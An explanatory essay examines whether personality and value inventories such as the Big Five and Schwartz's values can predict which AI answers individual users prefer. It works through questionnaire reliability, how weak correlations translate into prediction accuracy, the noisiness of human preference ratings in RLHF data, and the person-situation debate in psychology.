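# Do personality and value inventories predict what people want from AI responses?

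## What the inventories measure and what they would have to predict

A personality or value inventory is a standard questionnaire that scores a person on a handful of psychological dimensions. Psychologists have used these inventories for decades to study how people differ in temperament and in what they care about. Research on AI mostly uses inventories of the Big Five, a set of five broad personality traits, and of the basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in the 1990s. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, use both as short descriptions of a user, from which a system might predict how that user wants it to answer.

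Researchers are interested in inventories because of how developers train language models. Developers typically ask many people which of two answers is better, then train the model toward the answers most people prefer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) objects that the result suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of the judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. A system could learn which users belong to the 40% from their past choices, but a new user has none (recommender researchers call this the cold start), whereas an inventory takes only minutes to complete. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, propose Big Five traits as a hidden signal that organises a user's scattered preferences. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment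 of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, propose steering a model's advice by the user's Schwartz values.

### Personality traits

The Big Five are openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organised, self-disciplined), extraversion (sociable, talkative), agreeableness (trusting, sympathetic) and neuroticism (anxious, easily upset). Some researchers reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003) describes the scheme as a hierarchy. Each broad trait summarises several narrower facets, such as sociability within extraversion, and each facet covers many more specific traits, such as being talkative.

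In the University of Texas' *Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, the respondent rates ten pairs of adjectives from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Two of the pairs, "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and "Reserved, quiet", measure extraversion. The second describes the opposite of extraversion, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 8. Someone who answers 6 and 3 gets 6 and 5, which average to an extraversion score of 5.5. The score places a person relative to a population, because whether 5.5 is high depends on how other people answer.

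The flipped items are there because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and if every item pointed the same way, that habit would be mistaken for a trait. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, balanced the two directions on every scale of their 60-item form so that indiscriminate agreement cancels out.

Forms differ mainly in length. The ten-item form takes about a minute, the older 44-item Big Five Inventory about five, and the 240-item NEO Personality Inventory about 45, though the NEO also scores six facets of each trait. Gosling and colleagues gave both the ten-item and the 44-item form to 1,813 students. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.65 for openness to 0.87 for extraversion, so the ten-item form captures much of what the longer one measures, though more for some traits than others. Asking people to rate themselves on a trait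 by name is riskier. In a pilot study, students' ratings of themselves as "conscientious" correlated only 0.22 with their scores on the conscientiousness scale, apparently because laypeople don't understand the word the way psychologists do.

An inventory's length also matters because of what Soto and John discuss as a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity. Broad traits predict many outcomes modestly, while narrow facets are better predictors of the few outcomes that closely match them. People's preferences about AI answers may well be narrow. If a preference for numbered steps is related to orderliness in particular, the full conscientiousness score will predict it less well, because that score also includes industriousness and reliability. A ten-item form has no facet scores to use instead.

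Type systems sort people into categories. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator has 16 types, based on four either-or distinctions (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving), and David Keirsey grouped these types into four temperaments. A type is easy to remember and paste into a prompt, but assigning one means splitting continuous scales in two. Two people just either side of the middle get different letters, while someone barely extraverted gets the same letter as someone extremely extraverted. This loses information that would be useful for predicting anything that varies by degree.

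### Values

Traits describe how people tend to behave and feel. Values, in Schwartz's definition, are desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person and serve as guiding principles. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. (Benevolence means care for the people one knows, universalism for everyone and for nature.)

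Schwartz's ten basic values form a circle. Values are neighbours when one action can serve both. Achievement is next to power, for example, because seeking success tends to bring status as well. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when seeking novelty (stimulation) undermines inherited customs (tradition). One axis of the circle runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 countries. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* (2025) lists the 19 narrower values of a refined version of the theory, which splits power into dominance over people and control of resources, for example,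 and adds humility and "face".

The circle also gives researchers a check on their results that the Big Five do not. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives the rule that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. If a wish for cautious answers correlated most strongly with security, for example, it should also correlate, more weakly, with conformity, and negatively with self-direction. A correlation with one of the ten values but not with its neighbours looks more like chance.

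The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which measures values without identifying them as the topic. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and rate how much like them each person is on a six-point scale. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, two for each value except universalism, which has three. Schwartz estimated that it takes five to six minutes. The version for the 19 refined values has 57 portraits.

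Some respondents see themselves in nearly every portrait and others in few. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey's scale, recommends centring the scores, a step that trait questionnaires usually omit. This means subtracting each respondent's average over all items from each of their value scores before comparing people or correlating values with anything else. If two people both score 5 on self-direction, but the first averages 5 over the whole questionnaire and the second 3.5, their centred scores are 0 and +1.5. Self-direction is a priority only for the second person, who rates it above their own average. Schwartz argues that scores should be centred because behaviour follows from trade-offs between values, which makes their relative importance the thing to measure.

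Poole and Jahanbakhsh build directly on this by having a language model rate how relevant each of the 19 values is to a request (0, 0.5 or 1). Their system multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and steers the answer toward the two values with the highest products. A relevant value that scores below the user's average gets a negative product, and the system instructs the model to give such values less priority. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that instruction, the answers matched users' value profiles less well.

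Centring removes differences in people's average ratings. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that these differences may reflect how strongly values guide people in general, as well as habits in using the rating scale. Centring also changes how values correlate with other traits. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between power values and agreeableness is −0.57 with centred scores and −0.25 with raw ones. Since each person's centred scores add up to roughly zero, a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. A correlation between a centred value and a preference therefore always partly reflects the other values.

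### Response preferences and three claims about them

A response preference is a person's choice between, or rating of, AI answers to the same request. Gârbacea gives the standard form of the data as "output A is preferred to output B for prompt P". Wanting to talk about physics instead of cooking is an interest, and trusting chatbots is an attitude to the technology. A developer couldn't use either to choose between two answers to the same physics question. A person's preferences also change with the task; they may want a quick answer when fixing a fault and a detailed one when studying.

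Three claims about traits and AI are easy to run together:

1. People with some trait like AI more overall.
2. People with different traits favour different responses.
3. A trait score picks the better response for one person and one request.

Only the last two support using inventory scores as coordinates, meaning a position in trait or value space that a system could use to choose how to answer. Overall liking does not, because it raises the ratings of all answers equally. In the invented example below, high and low scorers on agreeableness rate a warm answer and a plain answer to the same request from 1 to 7.

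| Pattern | High scorers, warm | High scorers, plain | Low scorers, warm | Low scorers, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall liking | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Same favourite, different strength | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Different favourites | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If agreeableness predicts how much people like answers overall, it correlates with the ratings of both answers. A study in which each participant rated only one answer could then report a relation between personality and satisfaction with AI. But more and less agreeable people both want the warm answer, so a developer who knew their scores would do nothing differently.

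Targeting requires the pattern in the last row, a trait-by-response interaction in which people with different scores favour different kinds of response. A statistical test for interaction can also be significant in the middle row, because the warm answer leads by 2 points in one group and half a point in the other, but both groups still prefer the warm answer. A significant interaction therefore supports targeting only if the preferred response differs between groups.

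Study designs differ in which of these patterns they can detect. How much a participant likes the answers overall doesn't affect a choice between two of them, because it applies equally to both. When participants rate answers one at a time, the researcher has to remove this overall liking by comparing each person's ratings of different answers.

Most of the proposals for AI assume that different people prefer different responses. Zhao and colleagues label their data on the principle that people like options that mirror their own traits, so they label a highly conscientious user as preferring highly structured tools. They make an exception for neuroticism, reasoning that anxious people seek safety rather than more anxiety, so an anxious traveller would choose a three-hour layover over a 45-minute one. These hypotheses are plausible, but the labels were built on them and so are not evidence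 of what people prefer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who state that they are not trying to predict users' choices, want the priorities in a response to reflect the user's value profile. A system could do that and still produce answers its users like less.

The claim about one person and one request is the most demanding of the three. Even if agreeable people favour warmth on average, the difference has to be large enough to change the decision for a particular user, it has to hold for the request at hand, and the resulting choice has to be better than what the developer would have chosen without the score. Psychologists call that last requirement incremental validity. Without a score, the simplest choice is to give everybody the most popular answer.

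### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

Most of the evidence on traits consists of correlations. To compute one, a researcher converts each person's scores on two measures to standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the two values for each person, and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if people above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.2 means they share 4%.

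Neither number measures how often a system would choose correctly. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) converts correlations into success rates, so that a correlation of 0.32 becomes 66% in one group and 34% in the other. Suppose users are split into equal halves, high and low on some trait, and being in the high half correlates 0.2 with preferring style A to style B. If the two styles are equally popular overall, 60% of the high half and 40% of the low half prefer A. A system that used a short questionnaire to measure the trait, then gave A to the high half and B to the low half, would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the trait.

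The equal popularity is doing much of the work here. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that Rosenthal's display dramatically distorts effects when the overall rate moves away from 50%, so other cases need their own calculation. If a share p of all users prefers A and the correlation is r, the halves prefer A at rates of p plus and minus r × √(p(1 − p)). For r = 0.2:

| Everyone preferring A | High half | Low half | Right if all get A | Right if each half gets its favourite |
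|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 55% | 65% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 79% | 61% | 70% | 70% |

When 70% of users prefer style A, the trait is as strongly related to preference as before, and the halves still differ by 18 points. But A is the better choice for both halves, so using the trait to choose a style gains nothing. A developer who gave the low half style B anyway would be right only 59% of the time, 11 points worse than giving everyone A. The gain is already zero when 60% of users prefer A. For the low half to lean toward B when 70% of all users prefer A, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44.

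Instead of splitting users in half, a system could use the whole score and serve B only to people with the lowest scores, but this would help few users. If the share of people who prefer A rises linearly with a normally distributed score, and the score correlates 0.2 with the choice, then in the 70% case only people more than two standard deviations below average, or one or two users in a hundred, are better off with B.

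A better defense of inventories is that they give several scores at once. Five uncorrelated traits that each correlated 0.2 with the same preference would together correlate about 0.45 with it. At roughly that strength, a preference held by 70% of people overall stops being the majority preference in some score groups. But the five traits may not all be related to the same preference, and real trait scores overlap somewhat, which lowers the combined correlation.

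However, researchers often average a person's choices over many requests before correlating them with a trait, which raises the correlation because averages are steadier than single choices. If a person's choices on any two requests correlate 0.2 with each other, a trait that correlates 0.2 with the average of ten such choices correlates only about 0.11 with any one of them. With two equally popular styles, using that trait to pick a style would match the person's choice on the next request about 55% of the time.

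## Retest studies of the questionnaires and of the preferences

The success rates so far were calculated without accounting for measurement error in the questionnaires or the preferences. Someone who fills in the same questionnaire twice gets somewhat different scores, and someone who compares the same two answers twice doesn't always pick the same one. Error in either measure shrinks the observed correlation between a trait and a preference, which psychologists call attenuation. Inconsistent choices also limit how often any system can predict a single choice correctly, however much information it has about the user.

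The standard check is test-retest reliability. Researchers give the same people the same measure twice, close enough together that nothing relevant should have changed, and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first score gives no information about the second.

### How steady the questionnaire scores are

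*A meta-analysis of dependability coefficients* (Gnambs, 2014) pooled 682 retest correlations for Big Five questionnaires from 74 samples with almost 15,000 people, all retested within two months. The median was about 0.82. Extraversion scores were the most stable, and agreeableness scores were slightly less stable than the rest. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) earlier averaged 848 Big Five retest correlations and found lower figures, from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion. Gnambs's two-month limit may explain part of the difference.

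Results for particular questionnaires vary around these averages. Most of the figures below come from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, which reports its own results alongside those of the original validation studies. The BFI-10 is a ten-item version of the 44-item Big Five Inventory and is separate from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory. The first row comes from *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (2022), in which Henry, Thielmann and colleagues retested 416 people on a questionnaire that measures six broad traits, the sixth being honesty-humility.

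| Questionnaire | Items | Interval | Retest correlations, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO-100 | 100 | 13 days | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Big Five Inventory, English | 44 | 2 weeks | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Big Five Inventory, Chinese | 44 | 5–6 weeks | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| BFI-10, English | 10 | 8 weeks | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| BFI-10, German | 10 | 6 weeks | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Ten-Item Personality Inventory | 10 | 6 weeks | 0.62 to 0.77 |

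Longer forms generally have higher retest correlations because averaging partly cancels errors on single items. In Henry and colleagues' data on one questionnaire, the median correlation was 0.65 for single items, 0.81 for four-item facets and 0.88 for the broad traits. But the rows in the table also differ in sample and interval, so the table can't isolate the effect of length. Three-month figures for the English 44-item form usually run from 0.80 to 0.90, higher than the two-week figures that Gosling and colleagues got from 118 students, so the choice of sample can evidently matter more than a couple of extra months.

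If scores follow a normal distribution and a system divides users into a high and a low half, a retest correlation of 0.88 means that about 16% of people would land in the other half the second time. With a correlation of 0.62, as for openness on the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, about 29% would. Most people who switch have scores near the middle, where the trait is least informative. Still, a system that relied on the one-minute form would treat more than a quarter of its users differently if it had asked them six weeks later.

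### Telling error from change

A low retest correlation can mean that the questionnaire is noisy or that people have changed. Henry and colleagues argue for an interval of about two weeks, which is too short for much real change but long enough that people are unlikely to remember and repeat their answers. Retests after months or years reflect both noise and real change.

Researchers can roughly separate error from real change by comparing retest correlations over a short and a long interval. If error is independent on the two occasions, the long-run correlation equals the short-run one multiplied by the stability of the underlying trait. Henry and colleagues cite an earlier study that retested three of the HEXACO traits after two years and found correlations of 0.80 for honesty-humility, 0.75 for agreeableness and 0.74 for conscientiousness. Their own 13-day correlations for those traits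 are 0.89, 0.86 and 0.88. Dividing the two-year correlations by the 13-day ones gives underlying stabilities of about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84. These estimates are rough because the samples differ, but they suggest that error and real change contribute about equally to the shortfall from a perfect correlation after two years. A stored trait score therefore goes out of date slowly. Even a 16-item form had an average retest correlation of 0.70 after 18 months, according to *Minor and inconsistent differences in Big Five personality traits*, which used the form to study vegetarians and vegans.

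Some of the error comes from the day a person answers. Gnambs attributes about 10% of the variation in Big Five scores to passing influences such as mood. Researchers often estimate reliability from how well a scale's items agree within a single sitting, which misses this error because a bad mood can push all the answers in the same direction and make them agree more. This method also underestimates the reliability of short forms that cover a trait broadly. The BFI-10's few items deliberately cover different parts of each trait, so the two halves of each scale correlated only 0.33 to 0.62 in *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates* (2025), even though the form's retest figures are acceptable.

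Retest correlations don't detect changes that everyone shares. If everyone becomes less organised by the same amount, everyone keeps their rank and the correlation stays at 1. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester* (2025), students rated themselves on the 44-item form in weeks 2–3 of a semester and again in weeks 8–9. Average conscientiousness fell from 3.52 to 3.28 on the five-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The students were rating the past week instead of their life in general, which makes such changes more likely. A system that compared them with a fixed norm would have placed many of them lower in November than in September, even if their order had hardly changed.

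Retest figures for the Big Five do not carry over directly to Schwartz values. The 21-portrait questionnaire has only two portraits for most values, so it is probably about as noisy as the ten-item trait forms. Centring can also lower the retest correlation. Someone who sees themselves in nearly every portrait will probably do so again next month, which raises the retest correlation of the raw scores. Centring removes this habit but leaves most of the error. Suppose half the variation in a raw value score reflects the value itself, 20% the rating habit and 30% error. The raw scores would have a retest correlation of 0.70, and the centred scores about 0.63, because the value would account for 50 of the remaining 80 parts.

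Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system steers each answer by the user's two highest-ranked values, so if measurement error swaps the second and third, the system steers toward a different pair. A developer would need retest figures for the centred scores and, better still, for how often the same two values rank highest.

### The same choice three days later

There is much less evidence on whether people's preferences among AI answers are stable over time. The most direct test is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants were shown questions from their own ChatGPT history, each with two answers, one of which drew on stored personal information. They rated which answer they would rather receive on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

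Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". It makes sense that strong preferences would be steadier, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap could easily be chance.

The 68% has a consequence for prediction. Imagine that each person has a stable preference about each pair and that any single choice matches it with probability p. Two choices agree if both match the stable preference or if both miss it:

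p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8, so a system that knew everyone's stable preferences would match about 80% of single choices. This ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a retest compares two noisy choices, while the ceiling compares one noisy choice with a perfect prediction. By the same reasoning, the ceiling would be about 85% for initially strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

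Weaker predictors also lose accuracy. In the earlier example, a trait that correlated 0.2 with preferring one of two equally popular styles predicted the right style for 60% of users. If that 60% refers to their stable preferences, and users follow those preferences in 80% of their choices, the trait would match only 56% of single choices. That total includes the 48% (0.6 × 0.8) where the prediction is right and the user follows the preference, and the 8% (0.4 × 0.2) where the prediction is wrong but the user chooses against the preference. Users' inconsistency would thus remove four of the ten percentage points gained over guessing, even if the trait score had no flaws.

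The calculation rests on several assumptions, and they pull the ceiling in different directions:

- **Every comparison is equally steady.** Suppose instead that people had a completely settled preference on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but a perfect predictor would also be right only 68% of the time. With a mixture of steady and unsteady pairs, the ceiling lies between 68% and 80%.
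- **The two choices are independent.** Anyone who remembered their first choice and repeated it made preferences look steadier than they are.
- **There are only two outcomes.** All 75 original judgments favoured one side, but participants could answer "about the same" on the repeat, and the researchers counted that as a failure to agree. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If 13 of the 75 repeats were ties too, participants chose the same side in 51 of the remaining 62 cases, or 82%, and p rises to about 0.9.

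Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The 75 judgments come from only ten people, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, the 95% range for the agreement rate would run from about 57% to 79%, and for p from about 0.69 to 0.88. The researchers also screened the pairs of answers for substantial differences, and preferences between more similar answers would probably be less steady.

So 80% is a reasonable working figure for retest consistency, though the actual rate varies. It is useful mainly as a warning about how to read accuracy scores. For example, the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could still improve by about 12 points on strong preferences, if those preferences are all about equally steady. But the paper describes the model's 72.8% accuracy on them as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%, which suggests that there is almost nothing left to gain.

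### Unstable ratings in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger but less direct body of evidence. 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it captures how strongly someone prefers an answer, but they acknowledge that it adds more noise within each person's responses than a simple choice would.

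Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to question whether such ratings measure preferences at all in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on such judgments.) They looked for cases where one person had rated answers to nearly identical prompts, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

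That figure includes pairs in which people rated two different answers, so it doesn't measure how often they contradict themselves about the same one. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other pairs, people may have liked one answer better. An appendix applies the same thresholds to a larger pool of 43,933 pairs and finds 55% inconsistent. Much of that 55% may also come from people scoring different answers differently, because PRISM participants usually rated four different models' answers to each opening prompt, and those ratings alone would produce up to 48,000 pairs with the same prompt.

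For a closer look Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. They had selected these pairs because the scores disagreed, so the 44 give no rate of inconsistency. What they offer is a set of examples, which the researchers sorted into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The person has no real preference but gives a score anyway | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
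| Constructed preference | 14 | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The score reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The person cares about the issue and hasn't made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

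Ghafouri and colleagues say that their sorting is interpretive. They labelled all 18 pairs with greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes, largely because they could think of no preference anyone might hold about such an exchange. Some cases may instead reflect how PRISM collected its ratings. After the opening turn, participants rated two answers from the same model side by side, and the two answers could be identical. One pair consists of a user's thanks for advice and a reply about investing money, with scores of 100 and 50. The participant could easily have seen both sliders on one screen and not bothered with the second.

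Of the two largest categories, constructed preferences are more promising for inventories, because in the other category people have no preference between the two answers for a trait to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the Kanye West reply can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depends on which thought comes first. Someone who dislikes conflict might think "balanced" eight times out of ten, and someone blunter only four. Their individual ratings would vary, but a trait could still predict how often each person thinks "balanced". Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this. They say a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on.

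Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea that people construct preferences to work such as the psychologist Paul Slovic's, and to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many survey respondents gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. In preference reversal, a classic result, people may choose A over B when they see the two together but give B the higher number when they rate each on a scale. A trait that predicts slider ratings in one study of AI may therefore fail to predict choices in another. Kirk and colleagues found a related mismatch in PRISM. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative and so on. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for picking a particular model's answer, though Kirk and colleagues note that differences between conversations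 and models may explain part of this.

Wording can also shift a judgment. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. These are judgments of harm, so they are weak evidence of how often people waver over the tone or length of an answer. The researchers also found almost no relation between inconsistent rating and demographic, psychological or behavioural measures, so a developer probably couldn't use a questionnaire to identify the users whose ratings are reliable.

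Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the inconsistencies come from inattention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with content and wording. Another objection is that better statistical models of noise could handle the problem. They agree that such models could be built, but think that having no preference needs different treatment from having one that depends on context. They concede that repeated ratings cost money and that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better models. They also leave open whether human ratings will matter less as developers turn to other training signals.

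The objection that noise averages out over many ratings has some force for a model that serves everyone, since random errors largely cancel across thousands of people (though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors don't). The objection is much weaker for personalisation, where the system has only a handful of ratings from each person. This is an argument for inventories, because a fairly steady trait score might add useful information when a user's few past choices are a noisy guide.

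### What noise on both sides does to a correlation

Attenuation has a simple formula if the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the preference measure)

If the true correlation were 0.30, the questionnaire's reliability 0.72 and the preference measure's reliability 0.50, the observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.72 × 0.50), or 0.18. The 0.72 matches Viswesvaran and Ones's average for conscientiousness, while the 0.50 is only an illustration. The three-day test suggests a lower reliability for single choices. Its 68% agreement and 32% disagreement would amount to a retest correlation of 0.36 if the two sides were equally popular.

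| Reliability of questionnaire | Reliability of preference measure | Observed, if the true correlation is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Replacing an average questionnaire with a very good one raises the observed correlation only from 0.18 to 0.20, because most of the noise is in the preferences. Measuring the preferences better helps more, but to raise their reliability from 0.36 to 0.80, researchers would have to ask each person the same question about seven times and average the answers, and people would soon remember what they had said. Researchers could instead gather more choices by varying the request, but those choices would then reflect differences between tasks as well as noise.

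A weak observed correlation may hide a stronger true one, because measurement noise weakens correlations. How much of that noise a developer can reasonably correct for depends on the purpose. If the aim is to satisfy stable preferences, it is reasonable to correct for noise in the choices but not in the questionnaire, because the system has to work with the score it gets. In the example, the relevant correlation is then 0.30 × √0.72, or about 0.25, rather than 0.30.

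The correction also depends on how accurately reliability is estimated. Given the sampling error in the three-day test, the retest correlation for a single choice could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.57. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.72, an observed correlation of 0.10 could then correspond to a true correlation anywhere from 0.16 to 0.30. Studies of traits and preferences could narrow this range by having participants repeat some of their comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate how consistent an individual is.

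## Observing the same people across situations

Repeating an identical comparison shows how noisy a person's choices are. In everyday use the request changes too, so someone who wanted a short answer yesterday may want a long one to a different question today. Psychologists argued for about twenty years over whether a general trait score can predict behaviour that changes with circumstances. They reached different answers for a person's average behaviour and for single acts.

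### Single acts and averages

The dispute began with Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel observed that questionnaire scores typically correlated between 0.20 and 0.30 with anything people did other than answer another questionnaire. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) reprints the passage in which he named this the "personality coefficient". Mischel also argued that behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of extraversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp, which used daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table. Behaviour in one situation correlated on average only about 0.14 with behaviour in another.

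Newcomb's result is more worrying for a developer than the personality coefficient. If behaviour varies between situations as much as he found, even a direct record of past choices is a weak guide to a new kind of request. A weak link between questionnaires and behaviour, by contrast, might only mean that the questionnaires are poor, in which case a system could use records of what its users choose instead.

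Funder argues that correlations of this size are more useful than they sound. Later work raised the upper limit to about 0.40, which is comparable to some of the best-known experimental effects of situations on behaviour. Funder adds that such correlations are enough to get 65–70% of either-or predictions right. This figure uses Rosenthal's conversion, which assumes that the two outcomes are about equally common.

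The most influential reply came from Seymour Epstein, who gave a 1979 paper the subtitle *On predicting most of the people much of the time*. Epstein's point was that a single act is a bad measurement, much like a single questionnaire item. If researchers average a person's behaviour over many occasions, the peculiarities of each occasion tend to cancel, and stable differences between people emerge. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates r, the reliability of an average over n occasions is:

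n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and n = 20, that is 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. In other words, if researchers observed people on 40 occasions and averaged two separate sets of 20, the two averages would correlate 0.83. The improvement is much smaller when the goal is to predict one new occasion, because that occasion still has all its own peculiarities:

| Occasions in the average | Correlation with a second average of the same length | Correlation with one new occasion |
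|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Suppose people choose between a short and a long answer, and the two are equally popular overall. If people's long-run rates of choosing the short answer spread smoothly from 0 to 100%, with a consistency of 0.2, a system given each person's exact rate would match about 69% of individual choices by always providing the length that person chooses more often.

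An inventory would predict a single choice less accurately than the person's long-run rate of choosing a style, because it only estimates that rate. A trait score that correlated 0.4 with the rate would correlate about 0.18 with any single choice. Giving the high-scoring and low-scoring halves the style each favoured would match a person's choice about 57% of the time.

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes data that closely fit this pattern. For a few weeks, participants carried a handheld device and rated several times a day, from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and so on they were being just then. The typical person's behaviour varied as much as their emotions did, and it varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Yet when Fleeson averaged each person's reports by week, one week's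 average typically correlated about 0.9 with another's. If participants made five reports a day, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that single reports correlated only about 0.2 with each other.

Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, because traits describe trends in behaviour well and momentary behaviour poorly. But the 0.9 is a correlation between two averages of behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a questionnaire predicts either of them. *How Stable, Really?* summarises later studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which questionnaire scores generally predicted people's average behaviour. In those studies people rated their own traits and behaviour, so a flattering or modest self-image could have inflated the agreement.

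### Stable patterns of variation

Averaging treats all variation between situations as noise. Mischel objected that some of this variation is a stable part of the person. A man who bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those above him could have the same average aggressiveness as a man who does the reverse. Two users could likewise have the same average liking for blunt answers, although one wants bluntness about code and gentleness about their poetry, and the other wants the opposite. A general score would put both users in the middle, and answers based on it would suit neither of them well.

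Mischel and Shoda (1995) call such patterns "if... then..." relations in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, and support them with observations from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child behaved in five recurring situations: another child teased or provoked them, another child approached them in a friendly way, an adult praised them, an adult warned them, or an adult temporarily excluded them from the group activity.

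The researchers compared each child's behaviour in each situation with how the other children behaved in it. This removed the ordinary effect of situations, such as everyone being more aggressive when teased. They then split each child's encounters into two separate sets, used each set to draw up a profile of the child across the five situations, and correlated the two profiles. If behaviour consisted only of a general trait, the usual effect of each situation and random noise, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Another was most aggressive in response to friendliness.

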